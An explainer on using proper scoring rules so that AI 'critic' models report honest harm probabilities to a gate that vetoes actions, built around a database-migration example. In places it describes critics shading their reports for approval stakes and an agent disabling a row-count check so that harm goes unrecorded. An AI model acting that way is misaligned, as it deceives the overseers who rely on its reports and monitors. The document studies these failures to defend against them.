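# Proper scoring rules for truthful harm reports from AI critics

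## The actor, the critic and the gate

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happens. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected grade only by reporting the probability it believes. Such rules are useful in AI safety when one part of a system has to warn about the actions of another. If the warning is a probability of harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action when that probability is too high, the protection depends on honest reporting.

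The *actor* proposes an action, the *critic* reports how likely that action is to cause harm, and the *gate* permits or refuses the action based on that report. The *designer*, whom economists would call the principal, is the person or organisation that sets the gate and the scoring rule. The critic can be a separate model or a separately trained part of the same system as the actor.

### From proposal to score

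Take a coding agent at work on a company's live database. One round goes as follows.

1. The actor proposes an action. Here it is a migration, a script that restructures the database tables and moves the existing data into the new structure.
2. The critic examines the script and arrives at a probability h, the *believed harm*, that the migration will go on record as harmful. Suppose h = 0.2. The critic then sends the gate a number r between 0 and 1, the *harm report*. Nothing in the wiring makes r equal to h.
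3. The gate compares r with the *harm threshold* t, here 0.1. At 0.1 or below the migration runs. Above 0.1 the gate refuses it, and this refusal is the *veto*.
4. A monitoring process records the *harm label* y, which is 1 for harm and 0 for none. The designer has to settle beforehand what counts, for instance any lost or corrupted rows within a week.
5. The scoring rule grades the critic on r and y. Under the Brier score, -(r - y)², a report of 0.2 earns -0.04 if the migration goes well and -0.64 if it does harm.

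If the critic reports its true belief of 0.2, the report exceeds the threshold of 0.1 and the migration does not run. The threshold is the harm probability above which blocking is better for the designer, and it is determined by how bad it would be to block a harmless migration and how bad it would be to run a harmful one. Step 4 is a problem when the migration is blocked, because there is no ordinary outcome to record. The basic model ignores this problem and assumes that every report gets a label.

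The gate receives only r, not the script, the database or h, so it treats two migrations with the same report identically, however different their risks are. The critic therefore controls the veto through its choice of r. A critic that believes 0.2 and sends 0.1 gets the migration through. A critic that believes 0.05 and sends 0.15 stops a migration that the designer would have wanted to run. The first kind of misreport benefits a critic with an *approval stake*, meaning anything it gains when an action goes ahead, apart from its score. The second benefits a critic that gains from refusals, as it might if its trainers punished it for every harm that got through and never for a needless block. A single outcome would not expose either misreport, because a migration with a 20% chance of harm still goes well four times in five, and one with a 10% chance goes well nine times in ten.

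In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) model a single agent that both acts and reports. The agent is rewarded for the accuracy of its report and for what the report authorises, but only the first reward encourages truthfulness. *Role separation* is an attempt to remove the second reward by having a separate critic, trained only on accuracy, make the report.

Words like "believes" and "gains" need some care when the critic is a neural network. "The critic gains from approval", for example, is shorthand for a property of the training objective. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), the source of the explicit critic-and-gate design, calls its model a reduced form. It claims that if the training objective rewards something besides accuracy, the highest-scoring report differs from the honest one, and training can lead the network to give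 that report whether or not anything inside it resembles a plan. The paper does not claim that a network looks up a private probability and then decides to shade it.

### Where the parts come from

Glenn Brier published his squared-error score in 1950 as a way to check probability forecasts of the weather. Lovén and colleagues trace the later theory through McCarthy's early formal treatment in 1956, Savage's 1971 theory of elicitation (how to draw out the probabilities a person holds by paying for them), and Gneiting and Raftery's comprehensive characterisation of proper scores in 2007. Weather is a simple case for this theory because a forecast of rain has no effect on whether it rains. Later work took up forecasts that influence decisions. Craig Boutilier studied an expert whose payoff is a proper score plus the expert's own interest in the decision that the forecast triggers, and Lovén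 and Tarkoma take their basic set-up from him.

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It has two meanings there, and neither matches the critic in the migration example.

The older one is the critic in "actor-critic" methods. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-step version. The critic estimates the reward that each available action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's own objective is -(R - Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. If R could only be 0 or 1, this would be the Brier score. A value critic of this kind estimates how good an action is, over everything the reward counts. The actor uses the estimate as advice, and the critic cannot refuse an action because there is no threshold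 that the action must meet.

Kenton and colleagues also use this example as a warning. They argue that the critic's numbers guide the actor, the actor changes the world, and the two together pursue reward. Someone who draws a diagram of the system with the critic as its only agent will miss this and conclude that nothing in the system has an incentive to influence the state of the world, since the critic only predicts.

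Safety critics, the second kind, are much closer to the design here. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains one for simulated robots that have to navigate, walk on four legs or turn an object in a hand. A binary signal flags failures such as a fall or a dropped object. In an environment where failures are tolerable, the critic first learns to estimate the chance that the robot will later fail if it takes a given action now. Then, while the robot learns a new task, the system uses these estimates as a gate, giving zero probability to any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

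A harm report concerns one action and one label, but the critic's estimate covers a whole future trajectory, so it depends on how the robot behaves afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that if the training data included the early, clumsy behaviour, even cautious actions looked dangerous, because reckless ones tended to follow. They therefore trained the critic on behaviour that it was already constraining. The estimate also gives less weight to later failures. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.9 per step, a failure that is certain to come in ten steps counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, although its probability is 1. The critic's training target is also partly a recorded failure and partly a later estimate from a delayed copy of the critic.

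Other safety critics deliberately distort their probabilities. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes one that overestimates the chance of failure. Its training objective contains an extra term that raises the estimate for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the data, and the term's weight sets the strength of the exaggeration. If the estimate for an action exceeds the threshold, the system draws another action, up to 100 times, and if none passes it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In simulated robot control this cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, so the exaggeration is clearly useful when a robot is exploring. But it mixes caution into the report. If such a critic estimated the migration's harm at 0.12, the designer could not tell whether the evidence supported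 0.12 or 0.06 plus a safety margin, and could not adjust the margin without retraining the critic. A design built on proper scoring keeps the report honest and puts the caution into t, where the designer can see and change it.

Some safety critics have no veto. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) multiplies the reward for each action by the safety critic's output, so that unsafe actions earn less during training. The paper's prose introduces this output as the probability of an unsafe trajectory, but its formal definition makes it the probability of a safe one, and only the formal definition fits the multiplication. The reduction can be too weak to deter unsafe actions. In one of the paper's examples, an action that breaks the safety constraint half the time still earns more than a safer one, because its original reward is so large. The paper's solution is to raise the safety probability to higher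 and higher powers until only actions that are certain to be safe keep their reward.

In May 2026, Lovén and colleagues combined the strictly proper score from forecasting with the threshold from gated control. They treat each decision as a single round with no later steps, so the number at the gate is again a plain probability about one action. Most of their paper concerns an agent that reports on itself. A separate critic, whose report replaces the actor's at the gate, is one of their two remedies.

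Their papers use p, the probability that an action succeeds. This report uses the probability of harm, h = 1 - p, and converts all their formulas accordingly. One of their examples, a report of 92% confidence in a code change, becomes a harm report of 0.08. A gate that requires at least 90% confidence becomes one that blocks reports above t = 0.1, so this change would pass. Inflated confidence in their papers corresponds to understated harm here. The Brier score is unchanged because the report and the label both flip, which leaves the squared distance between them the same. The conversion assumes that every action either succeeds or does harm. A migration that aborts cleanly and leaves the data unchanged has failed in the ordinary sense but harmed no one, so "success" has to mean "no recorded harm" for h = 1 - p to hold.

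### Truthful, calibrated and correct

People use "honest", "calibrated" and "accurate" almost interchangeably of forecasts. For a gate they come apart.

A report is *truthful* if it equals the critic's belief about the action, r = h. If the critic believes 0.2 and reports 0.2, its report about that migration is truthful, whatever the outcome.

*Calibration* is a property of many reports together. A critic is calibrated if about 20% of the actions for which it reported 0.2 turn out harmful, and likewise for every other value it uses. Lovén and Tarkoma instead call a report calibrated when it equals the reporter's own probability, which is truthfulness in the sense above, and they say explicitly that they do not mean long-run frequencies.

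A belief is *correct* if it matches the real risk. The critic may sincerely hold h = 0.2 about a migration that, given everything in the script, has a 5% chance of doing harm. Its truthful report then makes the gate block a migration it should have let through. A scoring rule can remove the reason to misreport a belief, but the belief's accuracy depends on what the critic can see and how well it has learned. Lovén and colleagues assume that the critic observes the true probability exactly, so in their theorems a truthful report is automatically correct. Outside the theorems, truthfulness and correctness need separate evidence.

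Calibration is the easiest of these properties to measure, since it takes only a log of reports and outcomes, but it is too weak for a gate. Lovén and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter that always gives the average. Suppose the coding agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are routine edits with a 2% chance of harm and 20 are migrations with a 20% chance. The average harm rate is 5.6%. A critic that reports 0.056 for every action is perfectly calibrated, because the one value it reports matches the frequency of harm. With t = 0.1, the gate lets all 100 actions through, and the expected number of harms is 5.6. A truthful critic with the same knowledge would report 0.02 for the edits and 0.2 for the migrations. The gate would then block all 20 migrations, and the expected number of harms would fall to 1.6.

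The constant report can also fail in the other direction. With 40 edits and 60 migrations, the average is 12.8%, and the gate blocks every action, including the harmless edits. In both cases the gate can't tell actions apart because they all get the same number.

The Brier score does distinguish the two critics. In the first mix, the truthful critic has an average expected loss of about 0.048 per action and the constant critic about 0.053. The truthful critic does only slightly better, but a calibration test would give both a perfect score. The usual audits are tests of that kind. Reliability diagrams plot reported probabilities against observed frequencies, and expected calibration error summarises the mismatch in one figure. A system can pass these audits while reporting the same probability for safe and dangerous actions, which is why Lovén and colleagues, in their own experiments, compare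 reports with the true probability for each task instead of relying on frequencies alone.

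## Why a strictly proper score makes the honest report optimal

The truthful critic got a better Brier score than the critic that always reported the average. But honesty is the critic's best policy only if its true belief scores better than every other number it could report, not just the average. Some natural measures of accuracy don't meet this condition.

Absolute error, the distance |r - y| between the report and the label, is one of them. Suppose the critic believes that the migration has a 20% chance of doing harm. A report of r loses 1 - r if harm occurs and r if it does not, so the critic's expected loss, the average of the two weighted by its own belief, is

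0.2(1 - r) + 0.8r = 0.2 + 0.6r.

For a belief of 0.2, the expected absolute error grows with the report r. The honest report of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.32, while a report of 0 has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.2. The best report is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 for every belief above 0.5. A critic that minimised absolute error would therefore report 0 for both a 2% risk and a 45% risk, and a gate with threshold t = 0.1 would let both actions through.

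For a yes-or-no event, minimising absolute error is the same as maximising the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, the technical report behind their 2007 article) shows that the linear score is also improper for forecasts of continuous quantities. In both cases it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of whatever they think most likely.

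Classification accuracy, which counts a report as right if it falls on the correct side of 0.5, has a milder fault. With h = 0.2, every report below 0.5 is right 80% of the time, so the honest report scores the same on average as a report of 0.05. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) explains that accuracy depends only on the predicted label, not the probability behind it.

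### Two scores that work

Write S(r, y) for the score that a report r earns when the label is y. A critic with belief h expects a report of r to earn

h·S(r, 1) + (1 - h)·S(r, 0).

The score is *proper* if, for every h between 0 and 1, no report has a higher expected score than r = h. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, and absolute error is neither.

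The Brier loss is (r - y)². A report of r costs (1 - r)² if harm occurs and r² if it does not, so the expected loss is

h(1 - r)² + (1 - h)r² = h - 2hr + r² = (r - h)² + h(1 - h).

The last term, h(1 - h), comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and does not contain r, so no report can reduce it. The other term is a square, which is zero when r = h and positive for any other report. The honest report is therefore the only one that minimizes the expected score, whatever h is, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

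With h = 0.2, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.16, and a report of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825. The understatement loses less than the honest report when the migration goes well (0.0025 against 0.04) but more when harm occurs (0.9025 against 0.64). Harm is the less likely outcome, but the extra loss when it occurs is large enough to outweigh the more frequent saving.

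The logarithmic score is log r if harm occurs and log(1 - r) if it does not. Its expected value is h log r + (1 - h) log(1 - r), and the slope of this expression as r changes is

h/r - (1 - h)/(1 - r) = (h - r) / (r(1 - r)).

The slope of the expected score is positive when the report r is below the belief h and negative when r is above h. The expected score is therefore highest only at r = h, so the logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

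The table gives the expected loss of several reports when h = 0.2. The logarithmic score uses natural logarithms and has its sign reversed, so that lower is better in every column.

| Report | Absolute error | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.2000 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.1961 | 0.929 |
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.1825 | 0.640 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.1700 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.320 | 0.1600 | 0.500 |
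| 0.4 | 0.440 | 0.2000 | 0.592 |

The Brier and logarithmic columns have their minimum in the same row but differ greatly for a report of 0. The Brier loss is never more than 1. Under the logarithmic score, a critic that reports 0 has called the harm impossible, and its loss is infinite if the harm occurs. A designer can avoid infinite losses by restricting reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the loss at about 6.9 and keeps honesty optimal for any belief within that range.

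Machine learning already uses the logarithmic score widely. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* notes that it corresponds to the cross-entropy loss for classification. A critic that learns to classify actions as harmful or harmless with this standard loss is therefore already trained on a strictly proper score.

### The general form

Both scores come from a single construction. Take a strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upwards throughout and has no straight stretches. Write G' for its slope, and let the score be

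S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 - r)G'(r) if harm occurs, and

S(r, 0) = G(r) - rG'(r) if it does not.

Gneiting and Raftery prove that a score for a yes-or-no event is strictly proper if and only if it has this form. Their one technical condition is that the score must be finite, except possibly when the report gave zero probability to what happened.

*Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025), a dissertation on proper scoring rules, includes a drawing that makes the construction easier to follow. G is an upward-bending curve plotted over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The score for a report r comes from the tangent at r, the straight line that touches the curve there and has the same slope. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if harm occurs, and its height at 0 is the score if no harm occurs. Its height at h is the expected score, because that is the average of the heights at 1 and 0 with weights h and 1 - h.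 The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the tangent at any other report passes below the curve at h, and only the tangent at h reaches it.

The gap between the curve and the ruler at h is the expected cost of the misreport. It is known as the *Bregman divergence* of G:

D(h, r) = G(h) - G(r) - G'(r)(h - r).

For the Brier score, G(q) = q² - q. At r = 0.05, the curve's height is -0.0475 and its slope is -0.9. The ruler's ends are at -0.0025 and -0.9025, the two Brier scores for a report of 0.05. At h = 0.2, the ruler is at -0.1825 and the curve is at -0.16, so the gap is 0.0225, which is (0.05 - 0.2)² as before. For the logarithmic score, G(q) = q log q + (1 - q) log(1 - q), and the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

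We can prove that no other strictly proper scores exist by using the same picture in reverse. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in h. Let G(h) be the height of the highest of these lines at h. G is convex because the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. If the score is strictly proper, a different line is highest at each h, so G has no straight stretches. Classification accuracy is not strictly proper, because all the reports on one side of 0.5 share a single line. Its G is a V made of two straight pieces.

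A small lie lowers the expected score more where G bends more sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so understating 0.02 as 0.001 lowers the expected score as much as understating 0.5 as 0.481. Under the logarithmic score, the first understatement lowers it nearly sixty times as much as the second, because the curve bends very sharply near 0 and 1. This is an advantage when the harms are rare and serious and the designer needs to tell a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk. The drawback is that the score drops sharply when a harm reported as negligible occurs.

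Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists could not agree on a scale for how good their forecasts were. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They trace the logarithmic score to I. J. Good in 1952, and the first clear statement of the general property, that honest reporting is optimal, to McCarthy. McCarthy also worked out the convex form, now named after Savage, for events with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery proved it rigorously and extended it to outcomes of any kind, such as temperatures or amounts of rain.

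### Which changes to the score are safe

A designer who wants to avoid negative scores might give the critic 100 - 100(r - y)² points. With h = 0.2, the honest report now scores 84 points on average and a report of 0.05 scores 81.75. The honest report is still best because multiplying any strictly proper score by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which report has the highest expected score. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) points out that the multiplier and the constant may even differ from one reporter to another, as long as they do not depend on the reports.

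Waghmare and Ziegel also allow adding any amount that depends only on the outcome. For example, the designer could deduct ten points from the critic whenever an action does harm, whatever the critic reported. The critic would score lower on average, but its choice of r would not affect the deduction.

Multiplying the score multiplies the expected loss from a misreport by the same factor. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows this in general form. In the points scheme, the expected loss from reporting 0.05 rises from 0.0225 to 2.25. When the score is the critic's only reward, either loss makes honesty optimal, and its size matters only if the critic has something else to gain. Publications can also seem to disagree because they scale the score differently. Gneiting and Raftery's Brier score adds the squared error on "harm" to the squared error on "no harm", so it is exactly twice the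 one used here.

The constant would matter if the critic could decline to report. The Brier score is never above zero, so a critic that received a score of zero for staying silent would do best to stay silent. Lovén and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the reporter always takes part.

Other adjustments that look harmless can change the best report. Suppose harm is rare in the training data, so the designer multiplies the loss by five whenever harm occurs. The expected Brier loss becomes 5h(1 - r)² + (1 - h)r², and the best report is 5h/(5h + 1 - h). A critic that believes the probability of harm is 0.2 should now report about 0.56. The designer can compensate by raising the gate from 0.1 to about 0.36. Otherwise, the gate will block many actions that should run.

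The skill scores that meteorologists use distort reports for a similar reason. A skill score compares the forecaster's loss with that of a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For a single migration with a reference forecast of 0.1, the reference forecast's loss is 0.81 if harm occurs and 0.01 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers makes the critic's loss count 81 times as much in the harmless case, so a critic that believes the probability of harm is 0.2 gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.003. But Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

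Capping the loss can be worse. Suppose a designer using the logarithmic score caps the loss on any one action at 2, so that a single surprise cannot dominate training. A critic with h = 0.2 that reports 0 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 it expects from reporting 0.2. Under this cap, 0 is the best report for every belief below about 0.31. Restricting the range of reports, as described above, also keeps the loss finite, without this effect.

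### The premises

Strict properness is a fact about a formula. To conclude that a critic will report honestly, the designer needs five premises as well.

1. The critic maximises its expected score.
2. The score is the critic's only payoff.
3. The designer observes the label for every report.
4. The report does not affect the label.
5. The designer applies the score that it announced.

If all five conditions hold and the score is strictly proper, the critic's best report on each action is r = h. This is true even if the designer does not know h and the critic does not know the gate's threshold.

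The derivation uses every premise. Premise 2 keeps other terms, such as a gain from approval, out of the sum that the critic maximises. Premise 3 is needed because the expected score averages over both labels, and a critic whose label never arrives receives neither score. Carvalho and colleagues describe market analysts who forecast sales of a product that may never go into production. A veto can hide a harm label in the same way.

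Premise 4 allows h to stay fixed while r varies. If the report changed the chance of harm, the critic would be choosing the belief along with the report. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which studies advisers whose reports can contain much more than a number, explicitly assumes that the label has the same probability distribution whatever the adviser reports, and calls this action-neutrality. Premise 5 depends on the order of events. In Wu's account, the principal posts the scoring rule, the predictor reports, the outcome occurs, and the predictor then receives its score. If the designer could rewrite the rule after seeing the report, the critic would have a reason to anticipate the revised rule instead of responding to the posted one.

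### Attitudes to risk

The first premise can fail even when the other four hold, because a critic might care about more than its average score. Suppose it earns 1 - (r - y)² points and is risk-averse, meaning that each extra point is worth less to it than the one before. With h = 0.2, an honest report earns 0.96 points if the migration goes well and 0.36 if it does harm. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. The risk-averse critic will accept a lower average score to bring its two possible scores closer together, so it moves its report towards 0.5.

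The size of the shading depends on how strongly the critic dislikes risk. If the value of the points is their square root, the critic maximises

0.2√(1 - (1 - r)²) + 0.8√(1 - r²),

and its best report is about 0.26. At a gate with t = 0.1, this critic would cause a veto whenever it believed the chance of harm to be above about 4.6%. The designer would lose many useful actions without knowing why, although the errors would at least be on the cautious side.

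A risk-seeking critic errs in the dangerous direction by understating low probabilities of harm. If it values points at their square, so that high scores are disproportionately attractive, its best report is 0 whenever it believes the probability of harm is below one third. The gate then passes an action that the critic thinks has a 30% chance of doing harm.

Lottery payments solve both problems in theory. Instead of awarding points, the designer awards a fixed prize with probability 1 - (r - y)². A critic that believes 0.2 wins with probability 0.84 if it reports 0.2, and with probability 0.8175 if it reports 0.05. Because the only possible results are the prize and nothing, a critic that prefers the prize and follows expected utility theory will want the highest chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. The honest report gives it that chance, so the designer does not need to know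 how risk-averse the critic is. The method requires a score with upper and lower limits, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score would therefore need a restricted range of reports.

No lottery is needed when training a neural network on its average loss. Suppose 1,000 migrations in the training data look identical to the critic and 200 of them did harm. The critic has to give them all the same report r, so the total Brier loss is 200(1 - r)² + 800r², which is lowest at r = 0.2. The losses are added without being transformed, and risk aversion would appear only if the designer applied something like the square root above to each score before adding them. Risk neutrality, the assumption that only the average matters, is therefore a natural model of the training objective, whereas for a human expert paid in money it is a substantive claim about psychology.

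Waghmare and Ziegel state that a score is strictly proper if and only if its average loss over pairs of inputs and outcomes is lowest only at the true conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each outcome given the input. Here, the critic's "belief" in the incentive argument corresponds to the frequency of harm among actions that look the same to it. Wu adds that the model must be able to represent those probabilities. A critic too small to do so can only approximate them, and the choice of score then affects which errors it makes, since different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. The result also does not guarantee that training will find the optimum.

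The way a designer selects among trained critics can still introduce risk-seeking. Lovén and colleagues cite work by Jens Witkowski and others on forecasting competitions, where a winner-take-all prize pushes forecasters towards extreme reports. Picking the best scorer on a short test creates a similar contest. Suppose one critic reports 0.2 for migrations that each have a 20% chance of harm, and a second critic reports 0.05. On a test of one migration, the second critic wins 80% of the time. On ten independent migrations it still wins about 38% of the time, because it scores better whenever fewer than one in eight does harm, but on 400 it almost never wins.

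## From an honest report to a correct veto

The examples so far have used a harm threshold of 0.1. A designer can derive this number from two amounts, the benefit B of running a harmless action and the loss L from running a harmful one. If a blocked action is worth nothing, running an action whose harm probability is h has an average value of

(1 - h)B - hL.

This is negative when h is greater than

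t = B/(B + L),

so the gate should block above t. With B = 1 and L = 9, t = 0.1. Running the migration with h = 0.2 would be worth 0.8 - 1.8 = -1, while one with h = 0.05 would be worth 0.95 - 0.45 = 0.5. Only the ratio of L to B matters. If a harm is 99 times as bad as a harmless run is good, the threshold is 0.01, and at 999 times it is 0.001.

In practice a blocked action is rarely worth exactly nothing. Lovén and Tarkoma give a more general break-even formula. If a blocked action is worth K, it becomes

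t = (B - K)/(B + L).

If an engineer takes over each blocked migration and achieves a value of 0.4, t falls to 0.06. If each veto delays a release and the delay loses 0.5 in value, K is -0.5 and t rises to 0.15.

K also has to include any harm that would happen without the action. Suppose the database is already failing and has an 8% chance of losing data even without the migration. Then K = -0.72 and t = 0.172, so a migration with h = 0.12 should go ahead. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build a comparison of this kind into the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a predictor that estimates probabilities without any stake in the outcome, and the guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(h/(1 - h)), too far above their level under abstention. Such a gate needs one estimate for running the action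 and another for blocking it, but we can only observe the outcome of whichever one happens.

The designer loses (B + L)|h - t| on average by making the wrong decision. That is 1 for letting the migration with h = 0.2 run and 0.5 for blocking the one with h = 0.05.

### A proper score as a sum over gates

If the critic reports 0.9 for a migration with a 20% risk, the designer loses nothing, because the gate blocks it either way, but the Brier score still penalises the error. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) relates these two kinds of loss through a method for comparing forecasters that includes every proper score, and every simple choice between two decisions, as special cases.

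Take a gate with any threshold c between 0 and 1, and choose units so that B + L = 1. Blocking a harmless action then costs c, and letting a harmful one run costs 1 - c. Apart from some technical conditions and terms that do not depend on the report, every proper score is a weighted sum of these losses over all possible gates. Let w(c) be the weight on the gate with threshold c. If harm occurs, the gates that made a mistake are those with thresholds from r up to 1, which let the action run. If no harm occurs, they are those with thresholds below r, which blocked it. The total losses are therefore

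∫ w(c)(1 - c) dc from r to 1 if harm occurs, and

∫ w(c)c dc from 0 to r if it does not.

If every gate has the same weight, w(c) = 2, the integrals are (1 - r)² and r², which is the Brier loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through this case and leaves the logarithmic score to the reader. For that score, the weight is 1/(c(1 - c)). The factor 1 - c cancels in the first integral, leaving ∫ dc/c from r to 1, which is -log r. In the second, c cancels, which gives -log(1 - r).

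*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts, checked the logarithmic weights by simulation. It measured how far a simple average of forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster in two ways, first from the logarithmic score and then by adding up losses over all thresholds. Both gave 0.0891 bits per round.

This form gives another explanation of why honesty is optimal. If a critic believes h but reports r, the misreport changes the decision at exactly those gates whose threshold c lies between h and r, and each change adds |h - c| to the expected loss. With w(c) = 2, these losses add up to (h - r)², the same Bregman divergence as before. A score is strictly proper if its weight is positive almost everywhere, because then every misreport changes the decision at some gates with positive weight. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely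 compares the result to the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into simple waves.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shows how auditors can use this to score a classifier that does not disclose its probabilities. The auditor draws a threshold c at random, asks only whether the classifier's probability is at least c, and computes the loss of a gate with threshold c once the label is known. Twice the average of these losses is an unbiased estimate of the Brier loss, though it is noisier than an estimate from the full probabilities.

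### Choosing a score for rare harms

The weights matter most when harms are rare and very costly, because the designer's threshold is then close to zero.

| Threshold c | L/B at that threshold | Brier weight | Logarithmic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2 | 1,001 |

Only 1% of the Brier score's weight lies on thresholds below 0.01. Suppose B = 1 and L = 999, so that t = 0.001, and a critic reports 0.001 for an action with a 1% chance of harm. The gate allows the action, and the designer's expected net loss is 1,000 × 0.009 = 9, or nine times the benefit of a harmless action. The critic's expected Brier loss rises by only 0.000081, less than 1% of the 0.0099 expected from an honest report. Its expected logarithmic loss rises by 0.014, about 25% of the loss expected from an honest report.

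Honesty is optimal under both scores, so the difference between them matters mainly for a critic that hasn't reached the optimum in training. A small network trained on the Brier loss can reduce its average loss more by separating 40% risks from 60% risks than by separating 0.1% risks from 1% risks, even though a gate at 0.1% would block both of the larger risks.

The Brier and logarithmic scores rank ASSA and MCSTAT, two of the forecasts compared in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), in opposite orders. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score over all others, but a designer who knows the approximate costs does have a reason to prefer one.

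One option is to put all the weight in a spike at the gate's own threshold, t. The critic's loss is then proportional to the designer's. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes such a spike as the score for a single application, and smoother weights as mixtures of many applications. The spike score isn't strictly proper, since every report on the correct side of t gets the same score, and the designer can't move the threshold later without retraining the critic. A network also learns little from a spike, because a small change in the report usually doesn't change the loss.

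Extra weight near t avoids these problems if the weight elsewhere stays positive. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends such uneven weights for medical risk models when the relevant thresholds are known. For the rare-harm example, the designer could set w(c) = 2,000 below 0.01 and leave it at 2 above. Reporting 0.001 instead of 0.01 would then add 0.081 to the critic's expected loss, a thousand times as much as under the ordinary Brier score. A critic that reported 0 for an action that turned out harmful would have a loss of about 20.9, which is large but finite, whereas its loss under the logarithmic score would be infinite.

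Lovén and colleagues favour the Brier score's equal weights, but their argument concerns a reporter that gains from approval. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes the ratio of the two costs and averages over how common the bad outcome might be. This would suit a designer who knows how bad a harm is but expects the harm rate in deployment to differ from the rate in testing. The paper also relays David Hand's warning about the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. For a calibrated classifier, this area amounts to a mixture of cost-weighted errors, with undesirable weights that the user never chose.

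No choice of weights can make up for a shortage of recorded harms. Suppose each action has a 1% risk of harm, and the designer wants to tell the honest critic from the one that reports 0.001. The honest critic's average advantage reaches two standard errors after about 1,100 labelled actions under the logarithmic score and about 2,000 under the Brier score, and even those 2,000 would include only about twenty harms.

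### Harm and the record of harm

A strictly proper score elicits the critic's probability that y = 1, which means the probability of *recorded* harm. If the monitoring process catches 40% of harmful migrations and raises no false alarms, a critic that puts the real risk at 0.2 should report 0.08. The report is truthful, but the gate with t = 0.1 lets the migration run even though the critic puts the real risk above t.

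If the monitor caught 40% of harms of every kind, the designer could correct for this by lowering the threshold to 0.04, but detection rates usually differ between kinds of harm. A migration that crashes the database is obvious at once, while one that swaps two similar columns may go unnoticed for months. If the monitor catches every crash and one swap in ten, a migration with a 0.2 risk of a crash gets an honest report of 0.2, while one with a 0.2 risk of a swap gets 0.02, and the gate blocks only the first.

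Delayed harm has the same effect. The label in the migration example covers one week, so damage to an archive that staff open once a quarter will mostly count as no harm. A longer window would catch more of this damage, but the critic would wait longer for its score, and more of the recorded damage would have other causes.

More data does not necessarily teach a critic to predict harm rather than records of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider two theories that a learning system might hold about its labels: that the label is 1 when harm has occurred, or that it is 1 when the recording process registers harm. As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so the data favour neither. If the recording fails, the labels still come from the faulty process, so the evidence favours the second theory.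 A critic trained to predict the labels would then score best by predicting the recording failures too.

In the same paper, an agent exploits such a gap. If the label is reliable except in some hard-to-reach states, the agent can try to reach one of them so that the record shows no harm when harm has occurred. An agent could do this by disabling the row-count check before running the migration. An honest critic that foresaw the tampering would report a low probability of recorded harm.

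Human judges can also be fooled. Suppose a reviewer reads a summary of each migration and marks it harmful or harmless. The critic has worked out that a script has a 60% chance of damaging data, but that the reviewer would notice the damage only one time in ten. The report with the best expected score is then 0.06, the chance that the reviewer marks the script harmful. In 2021 Paul Christiano and others named the broader problem *eliciting latent knowledge*: how to get a model to report what it knows about the world instead of what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Training on a reviewer's verdicts can produce either kind of report, and the labels don't distinguish the two when the reviewer is right.

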